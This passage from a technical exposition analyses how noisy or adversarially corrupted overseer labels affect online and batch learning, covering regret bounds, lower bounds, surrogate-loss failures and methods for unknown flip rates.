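They focus mainly on models with no limit on the weights, where the damage can be far worse. In a 400-round simulation with a standard algorithm for this setting, they reversed the gradients in rounds 300 to 319, and the weights, which should have stayed near 1, moved away exponentially fast. They restore a bound of order √T + k by capping the size of the gradients and adding a penalty on large weights.

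Errors chosen by an adversary can add regret even when the inputs are easy. In *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (2020), the true losses are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, and an adversary alters only the feedback. If the best policy beats every other by at least Δ per round on average, regret is of order (ln K)/Δ + C, where C is the total amount of corruption. Ito notes that this bound is tight when regret is measured with the true losses, and gets a smaller one, of order (ln K)/Δ + √(C(ln K)/Δ), when it is measured with the altered losses. With Δ = 0.1 and C = 2,000, and ignoring constants, the bounds are about 2,046 and 350. A mislabelling overseer changes the feedback but not the quality of the learner's drafts, so the larger figure applies.

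### When the learner sees a label only for its own answer

Under bandit feedback, where the overseer reads only the answer the learner gives, the learner can still estimate every policy's loss without bias. It divides the loss it observes by the probability of choosing the policy it followed, and records zero for the others. If it follows a policy 5% of the time, it multiplies that policy's observed loss by 20, which makes up for the 95% of rounds in which it records zero.

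This estimate has a much larger second moment. For a policy with probability q it can be as large as 1/q, and when the proof weights these by q and adds them over K policies, the total is K instead of 1. Resler and Mansour obtain

regret ≤ 2√(TK ln K)/(1 − 2ρ)

The algorithm uses the raw observed losses in this estimate, and the analysis corrects for the noise afterwards. Correcting the losses first can make them negative, and dividing a negative loss by a tiny probability could violate the proof's condition that x ≤ 1. Under symmetric noise, the average raw loss is ρ + (1 − 2ρ) × the true loss. The constant ρ cancels when two policies are compared, so regret in observed losses is 1 − 2ρ times the true regret. The bound on true regret is therefore the bound on observed regret multiplied by the noise factor, 1/(1 − 2ρ).

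With 100 policies and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 4,292 without noise and 7,153 at ρ = 0.2. The noise factor is the same as with full feedback, but it multiplies a bound that is ten times larger because √K = 10. At ρ = 0.4 the bound is about 21,460, which is uninformative because the learner can't make more than 10,000 mistakes.

The regret bound is lower if the policies often choose the same answer. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) analyses Exp4, an algorithm that uses each label to update every policy that might have given the labelled answer. With M possible answers per round, its regret is at most √(2TM ln K). If the 100 policies pick from four candidate drafts, this bound is 607 without noise, and dividing by 1 − 2ρ as above gives 1,012 at ρ = 0.2.

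Errors chosen by an attacker are especially damaging under this kind of feedback. In *Adversarial Bandits with Corruptions*, Yang, Hajiesmaili and colleagues consider an attacker who sees which action the learner took before altering its reward. A good learner rarely tries actions that look bad, so the attacker only needs to spoil the best action the few times the learner tries it. The paper proves that an attacker with a budget slightly above √T can force nearly linear regret on any learner that doesn't know about the attack and would otherwise have regret of order √T. For example, a budget of order T^0.6 is enough for regret of order T^0.95. A learner that knows the attacker's budget Φ can keep its regret to about √T + Φ log T.

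### When inputs depend on earlier outputs

Both theorems assume that the inputs and true labels are fixed in advance. In deployment, a user who gets a poor answer may rephrase the question or give up, so later inputs depend on the model's earlier outputs, and through them on the overseer's earlier mistakes.

Most of the proof still holds without this assumption. If each new flip is independent of everything that came before it, the corrected loss still equals the true loss on average. In the running example, the learner's average loss still exceeds that of any single policy chosen in advance by at most 715 at ρ = 0.2. The final step, which compares the learner with the best policy in hindsight, does rely on the assumption. Natarajan and colleagues can take this step because the best weights for a fixed sequence don't depend on the flips. When inputs depend on earlier outputs, the flips help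 determine which policy is best.

Suppose the model's first decision determines which users stay. Half the time, policy A is always right and policy B always wrong for the remaining users, and half the time the reverse is true. Each policy averages 5,000 errors in 10,000 rounds, so a learner that also makes 5,000 errors does as well as either policy on average. But in every run, one of the policies makes no errors. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi use "pseudo-regret" for the comparison with the policy that is best on average, and "expected regret" for the comparison with the best policy in each run, which is always at least as large.

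Bounding the expected regret requires showing that the corrected totals of all 100 policies are close to their true totals at the same time. In each round, a policy's corrected loss differs from its true loss by a random amount that averages zero, and the two possible values of the corrected loss are 1/(1 − 2ρ) apart. By standard concentration inequalities for such sums, the largest overestimate among K totals averages at most √(T(ln K)/2)/(1 − 2ρ), however the inputs react. At ρ = 0.2, this adds 253 to the bound, raising it from 715 to 968. The added term has the same noise factor and the same √T growth, so adaptive inputs mainly change the constant.

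In the linear model, a simpler argument covers the infinitely many weights u to compare with. The gradient errors affect the comparison with u only through the inner product of u with the sum of the errors. For any u of length W, this is at most W times the length of the sum. Since the errors average zero given the past, they are uncorrelated across rounds, and the length of their sum is on average at most L_ρX√T. The extra term is therefore at most L_ρXW√T, which doubles the original bound.

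Under bandit feedback the concentration argument is harder, because dividing by a small probability can produce very large reward estimates. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi change the algorithm so that it occasionally tries every action and adds a small bonus to each estimate. They use a union bound over all actions to prove a regret bound that holds with high probability, then average over the probability of failure. Without label noise, the resulting bound on expected regret for 100 actions is nearly four times their bound on pseudo-regret.

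Even a valid bound on expected regret may be less informative than it seems, because it compares the learner with a policy on the inputs that the learner's own behaviour produced, and that policy might have led to quite different inputs. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) point out in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that a learner can achieve low regret by steering into a situation where every action does badly. They propose policy regret, which compares the learner's loss with the loss it would have had by following the benchmark policy from the start, taking into account how the adversary would have reacted. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) uses the same measure for games in which an opponent responds to the learner's recent policies.

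No learner can guarantee low policy regret in general. With 100 policies, at least one has a 1% chance or more of being the learner's first choice. An environment could make every later decision wrong if the learner started with that policy, and right otherwise. The learner's ordinary regret is zero, since all policies do equally well after the first round. Its policy regret is at least about 1% of all rounds, however long it plays.

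A better guarantee is possible if the environment reacts only to the last m rounds. Arora and colleagues have the learner keep each policy for a block of rounds, so that most of the block reflects how the environment responds to that policy alone. A learner with an ordinary regret bound of C√T then has policy regret of at most about (m + 1)C^(2/3)T^(2/3). Label noise multiplies C by 1/(1 − 2ρ), and therefore multiplies this bound by 1/(1 − 2ρ)^(2/3), or about 1.41 at ρ = 0.2. This factor doesn't grow with T, but the average loss now approaches the benchmark at a rate of 1/T^(1/3), which is slower than 1/√T.

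Christiano's low-stakes argument can use ordinary regret because the value he gives each output already includes its effect on later users. The overseer therefore has to judge what an answer will lead to as well as whether it is good, which is harder, and will probably be wrong more often.

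## Can any algorithm pay less, and when does noise cost more?

The guarantees so far limit the regret of particular algorithms. Resler and Mansour prove that no algorithm can avoid the noise factor in general. Noise has a larger effect if one of the policies is always right, multiplying the number of mistakes by roughly the square of the usual factor.

### Hiding the best policy among lucky ones

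Suppose 99 of the 100 policies toss a coin on each draft, and the remaining one, which the adversary picks at random, is slightly better. Over 10,000 rounds a coin-tossing policy errs about 5,000 times, with a standard deviation of 50, but the luckiest of the 99 typically errs only about 4,875 times. If the better policy also errs about 4,875 times, it is hard to pick out even when every label is correct.

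Flips don't change the coin-tossers' observed error rate, because a fair coin stays fair if someone sometimes turns it over at random. They do make the better policy look worse. Observed losses shrink every gap between policies by the factor 1 − 2ρ, so a true error rate of 1/2 − δ looks like 1/2 − (1 − 2ρ)δ. The policy can make as few as 4,792 true errors at ρ = 0.2, or 4,375 at ρ = 0.4, and still appear to make 4,875. The advantage that can be hidden by luck therefore grows from 125 errors without noise to 208 at ρ = 0.2 and 625 at ρ = 0.4, in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ρ).

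A learner that can't identify the better policy keeps following worse ones, at an average cost of δ per round. Resler and Mansour set δ = √((ln K)/T)/(6(1 − 2ρ)) and show that in every round, any learner has at least a 1/4 chance of following a worse policy. Once T is large enough for this δ to be at most 1/2, it follows that

regret ≥ Tδ/4 = √(T ln K)/(24(1 − 2ρ))

The upper bound, 2√(T ln K)/(1 − 2ρ), has the same form as the lower bound but is 48 times larger. The two bounds therefore show how regret depends on T, K and ρ, but the constant could still be improved a lot.

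The theorem covers only flip rates above 1/4 and sets of at least e¹⁸ policies, or about 66 million. The first restriction is harmless. Noise can't make the problem easier, because a learner with correct labels could flip some of them itself. The ordinary lower bound for correct labels, of order √(T ln K), therefore still holds with noise, and it is enough below ρ = 1/4 because the noise factor there is less than 2. The second restriction comes from a technical estimate of how well the luckiest coin-tosser does. With 100 policies the constants change, but the argument is the same.

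The proof also flips each policy's loss separately, whereas in the running example one wrong label affects all 100 policies at once. This difference doesn't matter in this construction because the coin-tossers' observed losses are fair coin tosses whether or not the label was flipped, so the learner can't use them to detect a flip.

Resler and Mansour prove a lower bound of order √(TK)/(1 − 2ρ) for every flip rate ρ below 1/2 under bandit feedback, where the learner sees only the loss of its own action. No algorithm can avoid the noise factor in this setting either.

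### The price in labels

In the same construction, the better policy's observed lead after n labels is about (1 − 2ρ)δn, while chance differences between policies are of order √n. The learner can distinguish this lead from chance only once n reaches the order of 1/((1 − 2ρ)²δ²), so it needs about 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many labels as it would if they were all correct.

| Flip rate ρ | Noise factor | Noisy labels needed per correct label |
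| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 25 |
| 0.45 | 10 | 100 |

Going from ρ = 0.4 to ρ = 0.45 quadruples the number of labels, and the price has no limit as ρ approaches 1/2.

For batch learning, where the learner trains on a fixed dataset, van Rooyen and Williamson prove a weaker lower bound with a different argument. They measure the distance between two possible worlds by total variation, which determines how well anyone could tell them apart from one observation. Symmetric noise shrinks the distance between any two label distributions by the factor 1 − 2ρ. The distance over n labels is at most the sum of the distances for each label, so n noisy labels are at most as informative as (1 − 2ρ)n correct ones. If the smallest achievable excess error is at least C/√n with correct labels, it is at least C/√((1 − 2ρ)n) with noisy ones.

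This multiplies the number of labels by 1/(1 − 2ρ), while their upper bound implies a factor closer to 1/(1 − 2ρ)². For the error rate, noise widens the gap between their upper and lower bounds by a factor of (1 − ρ)/√(1 − 2ρ). This factor is at most 1.03 for flip rates up to 0.2, so the widening hardly matters for a moderately careless overseer. It rises to 1.34 at ρ = 0.4 and 3.6 at ρ = 0.49. They say they don't know which of the two bounds is loose.

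For large sets of policies, the lower bound is the loose one. Resler and Mansour draw the losses from a fixed distribution, so their proof also applies to batch learning. Given T noisy labels, no method can identify the better policy with probability above 3/4. When the two worlds are nearly alike, adding up distances overestimates the evidence, because evidence from many weak labels accumulates more slowly than the sum does.

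### When one policy is always right

The lower bound depends on every policy making many mistakes. Suppose one of the 100 policies always makes the correct decision, but the learner doesn't know which. With correct labels, the learner can discard every policy that makes a mistake and follow one of the remaining policies at random. Its expected number of mistakes is at most ln K for K policies, or about 4.6 for 100, no matter how many rounds it plays.

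Noise ruins this method, because the first wrong label would eliminate the one policy worth keeping. The learner has to be more forgiving. In 2009, Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz, in *Agnostic Online Learning*, analysed a learner that multiplies a policy's weight by √(ρ/(1 − ρ)) whenever the policy disagrees with the observed label. At ρ = 0.2, this factor is exactly 1/2. They prove that

expected mistakes ≤ (ln K)/(1 − 2√(ρ(1 − ρ)))

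At ρ = 0.2 the denominator is 0.2, so noise multiplies the clean bound by 5. With 100 policies, the learner makes at most 23 mistakes on average. This bound stays the same as the overseer's wrong labels accumulate, so the learner can become far more accurate than the overseer, a result that Ben-David and colleagues call quite surprising.

Their own proof works backwards from the last round, but one can also follow the weights forwards. Let s be the share of the total weight that belongs to the always-right policy. In a given round, let v be the share of the policies that are about to err, which is also the probability that the learner errs. At ρ = 0.2 there are two possibilities:

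- With probability 0.8 the label is correct, and the erring policies' weight halves.
- With probability 0.2 the label is wrong, and every other policy's weight halves, including that of the always-right policy. Relative to that policy, the erring ones have doubled.

On average, the erring policies' relative weight is multiplied by 0.8 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8. Because ln(1 + x) ≤ x, ln(1/s) then falls by at least 0.2v on average. It starts at ln K and never drops below zero, so the expected sum of the v values, which equals the expected number of mistakes, is at most 5 ln K. For other flip rates ρ, the multiplier √(ρ/(1 − ρ)) gives the smallest average factor, 2√(ρ(1 − ρ)).

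Few real sets of policies contain one that never errs, but the argument still works if the best policy makes a small number of errors. At ρ = 0.2, the same calculation adds at most 3.5 to the bound for each round in which the best policy errs. If the best of the 100 policies makes 10 true errors, the learner makes at most 23 + 35 = 58 mistakes on average. Once the best policy errs on more than about 3% of 10,000 drafts, the general regret bound of 715 is better.

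The next table compares the two bounds for 100 policies.

| Flip rate ρ | Weight multiplier after a disagreement | Increase over the clean bound | Total mistakes if one policy is always right, at most | General regret bound after 10,000 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 2.5 | 12 | 536 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 5 | 23 | 715 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 12 | 55 | 1,073 |
| 0.4 | 0.82 | 49 | 228 | 2,146 |
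| 0.45 | 0.90 | 200 | 919 | 4,292 |

### Why the factor is squared

The increase in the third column is much steeper than the noise factor. A little algebra gives

1/(1 − 2√(ρ(1 − ρ))) = (1 + 2√(ρ(1 − ρ)))/(1 − 2ρ)²

The numerator lies between 1 and 2, so the increase is between one and two times the square of the noise factor. When ρ is near 1/2, the increase is close to 2/(1 − 2ρ)².

A noisy label is worth roughly (1 − 2ρ)² of a correct one, both in the general case and when one policy is always right. Noise has a larger effect in the second case because the learner improves faster with more labels. In the general case, average regret after T correct labels is of order √((ln K)/T), so replacing T by (1 − 2ρ)²T multiplies it by 1/(1 − 2ρ). When one policy is always right, the average number of mistakes is of order (ln K)/T, so the same replacement multiplies it by 1/(1 − 2ρ)². Van Rooyen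 and Williamson find the same pattern in batch learning. If the error falls like 1/n with n correct labels, it still does with noisy ones, but under symmetric noise the constant in their condition for fast learning grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ρ)².

A simple example shows that the square is unavoidable. Suppose users ask one question repeatedly, the model always drafts the same answer, and that answer is equally likely to be good or bad. The learner's best strategy is to follow the majority of the labels so far. At ρ = 0.2, its chance of error is 0.5 in the first round, 0.2 in the second and third, and 0.104 in the fourth and fifth. Over all rounds, the expected number of mistakes is exactly 1/(2(1 − 2ρ)²), or about 1.39, compared with 0.5 without noise, when the first label reveals whether the answer is good. With six unrelated questions and a policy for each of the 64 possible sets of answers,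 the totals are 8.3 with noise and 3 without. In both cases the ratio is the full square of the noise factor, and no learner can do better on average over the possible truths.

### The distance between two label distributions

Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2023), in *Robust Online Classification*, complain that the original proof gives little intuition about how noise affects the bound, and leaves unclear which other kinds of noise behave the same way. Their answer is that the cost depends on how different the observed labels of good and bad drafts look, as measured by the squared Hellinger distance. For two distributions p and q over the possible marks,

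H² = Σ (√p − √q)²

H² is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they have no label in common. At ρ = 0.2, the two labels have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 for good drafts and 0.2 and 0.8 for bad drafts, so H² is 0.4.

The closely related quantity 1 − H²/2 measures the overlap between the distributions, and it multiplies across independent labels. Under symmetric noise it equals 2√(ρ(1 − ρ)), the same expression that appears in the bound of Ben-David and colleagues. At ρ = 0.2 it is 0.8 for one label, 0.64 for two and 0.8ⁿ for n. The best test of whether a draft is good or bad errs with probability at most half the overlap. So if two policies always disagree and one of them is always right, a learner that follows the better-supported one makes at most (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + ...)/2 = 2.5 mistakes on average. The sum in brackets is the factor of 5 in the Ben-David bound.

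To handle many policies, Wu and colleagues use a learner that estimates the distribution of the next observed label from the policies' predictions. They show that its total squared error, beyond that of the always-right policy, is at most 4 ln K, however long it plays. The learner makes a mistake only when its estimate is at least as close to the wrong label's distribution as to the right label's. Each mistake therefore adds at least a quarter of the squared distance between those distributions to this error. For flips, the squared distance is 2(1 − 2ρ)², so the learner makes at most 8(ln K)/(1 − 2ρ)² mistakes on average. At ρ = 0.2 that is 102 for 100 policies, which is worse than 23, but the argument works for overseers with any number of possible marks.

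However, when an overseer can give many different scores, ordinary squared distance is a poor measure of how informative those scores are. Suppose bad drafts get each of M scores equally often, while good drafts get half the scores slightly more often and the other half slightly less often. As M grows with the relative difference held fixed, the squared distance shrinks in proportion to 1/M, but the squared Hellinger distance, H², does not. The scores remain just as informative, so Wu and colleagues base their main results on the Hellinger distance.

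If each kind of draft has one fixed and known distribution of labels, the number of mistakes is provably of order (ln K)/H², and for some sets of K policies no learner can make fewer. This result also distinguishes between overseers who have the same noise factor. For example, an overseer who rejects 90% of good drafts but never approves a bad one has ρ₊ = 0.9 and ρ₋ = 0, which gives a noise factor of 10, the same as for symmetric noise at ρ = 0.45. But H² is 0.10 for the one-sided overseer and only 0.01 for the symmetric one, so the symmetric overseer's labels lead to about ten times as many mistakes. With the one-sided overseer, a single approval proves that a draft is good. In such cases the number of mistakes grows roughly in proportion to the noise factor instead of its square.

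Their most general bound covers noise that an adversary varies from round to round within known limits. In that setting, the number of mistakes is of order (ln K)²/H². They leave open whether the extra factor of ln K is necessary.

### Infinitely many policies

A model with adjustable weights represents an infinite set of policies, so ln K is infinite. The useful measure is the set's Littlestone dimension, L, which can be finite even when the set is infinite. L is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner when every label is correct and some policy in the set is always right.

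Ben-David and colleagues reduce the infinite case to a finite one, starting from a learner that makes at most L mistakes when given correct labels. For every choice of up to L rounds, they create an expert that runs this learner, reverses its decision in those rounds, and feeds the resulting decisions back to it as the correct labels. One of these experts behaves exactly like the always-right policy. There are about T^L experts, so ln K in the bound becomes L ln T. With L = 5 and ρ = 0.2, the learner makes at most about 230 mistakes in 10,000 rounds. Wu and colleagues obtain the same L ln T growth for flips, with a factor of order 1/(1 − 2ρ)², and a bound of order L²(ln T)²/H² for more general noise.

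For some sets of policies, noise raises the number of mistakes by more than a constant factor. The number would stay below L forever with correct labels, but it keeps growing with noisy ones. Ben-David and colleagues prove this with policies that each approve exactly one of all possible drafts. Suppose 1,000 drafts come up repeatedly in turn, and only one is good. With correct labels, the learner withholds everything until it sees an approval, and makes one mistake. At ρ = 0.2, about 40 bad drafts will have been approved both times after two passes, and about 8 all three times after three. Until the learner can rule out these bad drafts, it will keep sending some of them or withholding the good one. The number of passes this takes grows with the logarithm of the number of drafts, and the adversary can use more drafts in a longer deployment. Any learner's mistakes must therefore grow at least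 like ln T, which is slow, since ln T is only about 9 after 10,000 rounds and 14 after a million.

Computation can be a bigger obstacle. Take a linear model whose inputs and weights have length at most 1, and suppose some weights classify every draft correctly with a margin of at least 0.1. If the labels are correct, the Perceptron, a simple algorithm, makes at most 1/0.1² = 100 mistakes. With noisy labels, the bound becomes 100 × ln T × 5, or about 4,600 mistakes in T = 10,000 rounds. But to achieve it, the learner would have to run up to 10,000¹⁰⁰ experts, far more than any computer could.

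Even finding the policy that disagrees with the fewest labels can be hard. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives the example of rules that approve an item only if it passes every test on some list. With correct labels, the learner can start with all the tests and strike out any that a good item fails. When some labels are flipped, finding the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels is computationally hard, though other methods may still work.

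When that search is feasible, it is reliable. Diochnos presents a theorem that goes back to Angluin and Laird. If one of K policies is always right, the policy with the fewest disagreements has a true error rate below ε with probability 1 − α, provided that the number of labels is at least

2 ln(2K/α)/(ε²(1 − 2ρ)²)

For 100 policies, an error rate of 10% and 95% confidence, this formula gives 1,659 labels at ρ = 0 and 4,608 at ρ = 0.2. These numbers are larger than necessary, because the formula doesn't account for the faster learning that is possible when one policy is always right. If the drafts are drawn at random, the online learner that makes at most 23 mistakes in total has an average error rate of at most 10% after 230 labels.

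For linear models, an efficient learner may not be able to achieve this reduction. Ilias Diakonikolas and colleagues study batch learning with margin γ and randomly flipped labels. Ignoring logarithms, about 1/(γ²ε) noisy labels contain enough information to reach error ε, but their efficient algorithm needs about 1/(γ²ε²). They also prove a lower bound for two broad families of algorithms, which suggests that any efficient algorithm needs the extra factor of 1/ε. At ε = 1%, that factor means 100 times as many labels. With correct labels, the Perceptron is fast and needs few labels, so noise appears to multiply the number of labels an efficient learner needs by a factor that grows as the target error falls, even at a fixed flip rate.

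## What if the flip rates are unknown?

A learner can't compute the corrected loss without knowing the flip rate ρ. Under symmetric noise, though, a learner that chooses among fixed policies can use the observed loss instead. As under bandit feedback, the observed loss is on average (1 − 2ρ) times the true loss, plus ρ, so flips shrink the gaps between policies but don't change their order. At ρ = 0.2, a policy that makes 500 fewer errors than another will appear to make about 300 fewer.

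Resler and Mansour use this fact to show that Hedge can run on the raw labels, with the ordinary learning rate √((ln K)/T), and have the same regret bound as with the corrected loss. The two learners are identical, because the correction divides every loss by 1 − 2ρ and the retuned learning rate multiplies it by 1 − 2ρ. The correction also subtracts ρ from every policy's loss, which leaves the policies' relative weights unchanged. The learner can therefore run without knowing ρ, although a developer needs ρ to predict how long learning will take.

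### Smooth losses on raw labels

A model with adjustable weights is usually trained by minimising a surrogate loss, and doing this on the raw labels can fail badly. Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, prove this for convex potentials, such as the logistic loss. A convex potential is a smooth convex function of the score times the label that never increases, slopes downward at zero, and approaches zero as that product grows. For any convex potential and any flip rate between 0 and 1/2, there is a set of four examples that some linear model classifies perfectly, but the linear model that minimises the expected loss under the noisy labels gets two of them wrong.

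The four examples could be acceptable drafts from the running example, each described by two features. Minimising the average logistic loss at ρ = 0.2 gives weights of about 1.64 and 2.60, and the last column below shows the resulting scores.

| Draft | Features | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One clear case | (1, 0) | 1.64 |
| Two borderline cases | (0.05, −0.05) | −0.05 |
| One "puller" | (0.05, 0.25) | 0.73 |

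The weights (1, 0) would send all four drafts. But the clear case is labelled "unacceptable" one time in five, and a high score then incurs a large loss, so the first weight can't grow much. The other drafts have small features and need large weights to get a decent score. Raising the second weight increases the puller's score five times as fast as it lowers each borderline draft's score, and at the minimum of the loss both borderline drafts score below zero. If these four drafts keep recurring, a learner that follows the raw logistic slope in small steps will settle near these weights and withhold half of them. Its mistakes then grow in proportion to T, while the weights (1, 0) make none. Long and Servedio prove that stopping the training early or capping the total size of the weights doesn't prevent such failures.

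The linear model causes much of the failure. A model that could score each draft separately would give all four a score of ln 4 (about 1.39), which corresponds to an 80% chance of approval, and would send them all. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022) make this point in *What killed the Convex Booster?* with an algorithm that can build several kinds of model. On Long and Servedio's data, the algorithm can fail when it builds linear models, but it learns the best predictor at any noise level when it builds decision trees or nearest-neighbour rules.

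van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, prove a general version. If the model can represent every possible scoring function, then any loss that leads to the best classifier with correct labels also does so with symmetrically flipped ones. The price is that richer models need more labels. In an experiment by Natarajan and colleagues, an ordinary support vector machine, which uses the hinge loss, reached 90.8% accuracy on a curved two-dimensional dataset with correct labels and 88.5% with 40% of the labels flipped, with no correction at all.

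### Losses that need no correction

Some losses are safe even for linear models. Suppose the losses for the two labels add up to the same constant at every score, so that ℓ₊ + ℓ₋ = C. The corrected loss for an observed "acceptable" is then

[(1 − ρ)ℓ₊ − ρ(C − ℓ₊)]/(1 − 2ρ) = (ℓ₊ − ρC)/(1 − 2ρ)

If the losses for the two labels always sum to a constant C, the correction only shifts and rescales the loss, so the same weights minimise both versions. Counting errors meets this condition with C = 1. The only convex losses that meet it are straight lines, because C − ℓ₊ can't be convex if ℓ₊ curves upward. van Rooyen and colleagues call the resulting loss, 1 − ys, the unhinged loss, since it is the hinge loss without its floor at zero. A confident correct answer has a large negative loss, which offsets the large positive loss when the overseer mislabels a clear case. Minimising the unhinged loss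 gives the right decision on all four drafts above.

The squared loss is also safe for linear models with no limit on the weights, although it doesn't meet the condition. Flips multiply the average label by 1 − 2ρ, so the best weights shrink by the same factor and every score keeps its sign.

A loss can be immune to flips and still produce a bad classifier. Long and Servedio (2021) note in *The perils of being unhinged* that the unhinged loss makes the weights point toward the average input, with each input multiplied by its label. Suppose all drafts are acceptable, a quarter of them at (1, 0), a quarter close to (0.05, 1) and half at (0.05, −0.1). The weights (1, 0) again send every draft, but using the average input as the weights gives the last group a negative score. The unhinged loss therefore gets half of the drafts wrong even when every label is correct. Long and Servedio acknowledge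 that it has done reasonably well on natural data.

### Unequal rates move the decision threshold

Under class-conditional noise, even counting errors fails. Let p be the chance that a draft is acceptable, given everything the policies can observe about it. The overseer approves it with probability ρ₋ + (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)p. A learner that minimises observed errors will send the draft if this probability exceeds 1/2, which means

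p > (1/2 − ρ₋)/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

Natarajan and colleagues derive this shifted threshold. With equal flip rates it is 1/2, the correct value. With ρ₊ = 0.3 and ρ₋ = 0.1 it is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, so the learner wrongly withholds drafts with p between 0.5 and 0.67.

Suppose there are only two policies, sending everything and withholding everything, and 60% of drafts are acceptable. Sending is wrong on 40% of drafts and withholding on 60%, but sending disagrees with 54% of the labels and withholding with only 46%. A learner that uses the raw labels therefore settles on withholding, and does so more firmly as labels accumulate. It makes about 2,000 more mistakes than it would by sending everything over 10,000 rounds, and about 200,000 more over a million.

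No cleverer use of the same labels would help, because an overseer who never errs, judging drafts of which 46% are acceptable, would produce labels with the same statistics. In that case, withholding is better. A learner with no information about the rates behaves the same way in both cases. The best it can do is to send about 71% of drafts, which results in about 570 extra mistakes per 10,000 rounds in either case. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) notes that no non-trivial loss is robust to class-conditional noise at every pair of rates.

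The shift is sometimes harmless. Each good draft that a policy wrongly withholds adds 1 − 2ρ₊ to its expected number of observed errors, and each bad draft that it wrongly sends adds 1 − 2ρ₋. In the example these numbers are 0.4 and 0.8, so with raw labels, sending a bad draft counts twice as much as withholding a good one. If both flip rates are below 1/2, both numbers are positive, and a policy that makes neither mistake still has the lowest expected count. Raw labels are then good enough, provided that each draft fully determines its true label and the set of policies includes one that makes neither mistake.

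Wu and colleagues assume the first two of these conditions, and their learner can handle noise without knowing its exact rates. The condition on the rates also matters, because if an overseer rejects 60% of good drafts and approves 10% of bad ones, then 1 − 2ρ₊ = −0.2, and a learner that uses the raw labels gains by withholding good drafts.

### Weighting the two kinds of mistake

Natarajan and colleagues repair the threshold by charging different amounts for the two kinds of disagreement. A policy pays 1 − α if it withholds a draft labelled "acceptable" and α if it sends a draft labelled "unacceptable", where

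α = (1 − ρ₊ + ρ₋)/2

In the example, α = 0.4. For a good draft, the average penalty is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 for withholding and 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 for sending. For a bad draft, it is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for sending and 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for withholding. The average penalty for the wrong decision is 0.30 higher in both cases, so a policy's average penalty is 0.3 times its true loss plus an amount that is the same for every policy.

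Hedge can run on these charges. They never exceed 0.6, and dividing by 0.3 converts them to true losses, so the regret bound is 858 after 10,000 rounds with 100 policies, twice the bound for correct labels. When the loss counts errors, the charges equal the corrected loss multiplied by 0.3, plus a shift that is the same for all policies. In this form, the learner needs to know only the difference between the two rates, because α depends on nothing else.

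Weighting a convex surrogate loss always leaves it convex, but correcting it may not, as with the hinge loss. If the flip rates are equal, though, then α = 1/2 and the weighted loss is half the raw loss, so it still fails on Long and Servedio's example. Natarajan and colleagues prove a guarantee for weighted surrogates, but it includes a term for how far the model class falls short of the best possible predictor, and more labels don't reduce that term.

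### Estimating the rates

*Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (Liu and Tao, 2014) estimates the flip rates from the noisy labels alone. The overseer approves every draft with probability at least ρ₋, since even a certainly bad draft is approved that often by mistake. Likewise, the overseer rejects every draft with probability at least ρ₊. If some drafts are certainly bad and others certainly good, the lowest approval probability equals ρ₋ and the lowest rejection probability equals ρ₊. The learner can therefore estimate each draft's approval probability from the labels on similar drafts, and use the lowest approval and rejection probabilities as estimates of the two rates.

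The method depends on those extreme drafts. If even the best drafts have a 10% chance of being unacceptable, the lowest rejection probability in the example is 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36, so the learner overestimates ρ₊ by 0.06. If the worst drafts also have a 10% chance of being acceptable, the learner overestimates ρ₋ by the same amount, and the difference between the rates happens to stay correct.

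The probabilities also have to be estimated, and the minimum of many noisy estimates tends to be too low. Liu and Tao found that ordinary probabilistic classifiers estimated the probabilities poorly, and estimated ratios of densities instead. Their bound on the resulting model's excess loss may shrink only like 1/n^(1/4) with n labels, so halving it could take 16 times as many labels. They also assume that drafts come from one fixed distribution, while the regret bounds allow an adversary to choose them.

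A developer can instead have reliable experts label a small sample and compare their labels with the overseer's. With 100 good and 100 bad drafts, the estimate of ρ₊ − ρ₋ in the example has a typical error of about 0.055. This approach assumes that the experts are right and that the overseer errs on the sample at its usual rates.

Natarajan and colleagues suggest a third option, tuning α by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that does best on labels held out from training. In their experiments the held-out labels were noisy too. If the flip rates are unequal, scoring by disagreements with noisy labels favours the shifted threshold, so cross-validation can select the error it is meant to remove. It is reliable only where the shift would have been harmless or where some correct labels are available for validation.

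### Learning without the rates

Liu and Guo (2020), in *Peer Loss Functions*, avoid estimating the rates by comparing each policy with a version of itself that gets random labels. The learner takes three drafts and computes

peer loss = loss(decision on draft 1, label of draft 1) − loss(decision on draft 2, label of draft 3)

To see why this works, write a policy's observed error rate as

(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋) × true error rate + ρ₊ × share sent + ρ₋ × share withheld

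The last two terms depend on how many drafts the policy sends, not on whether they are the right ones. They are the same when the decision and the label come from different drafts, so the subtraction cancels them. The average peer loss on noisy labels is therefore 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋ times the average peer loss on true labels, and the same policy minimises both.

However, the policy with the lowest peer loss on true labels need not make the fewest mistakes. Peer loss rewards agreement with the labels beyond what chance would produce, so sending every draft and withholding every draft both score zero. In the example with 60% good drafts, the learner can't choose between these two policies, although withholding everything makes 2,000 more mistakes in 10,000 rounds than sending everything. This matches Liu and Guo's guarantee that the error rate is optimal if good and bad drafts are equally common,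 and otherwise exceeds the optimum by at most the difference between their shares, here 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. They can remove this gap by changing the weight of the second term, but the correct weight depends on the unknown flip rates.

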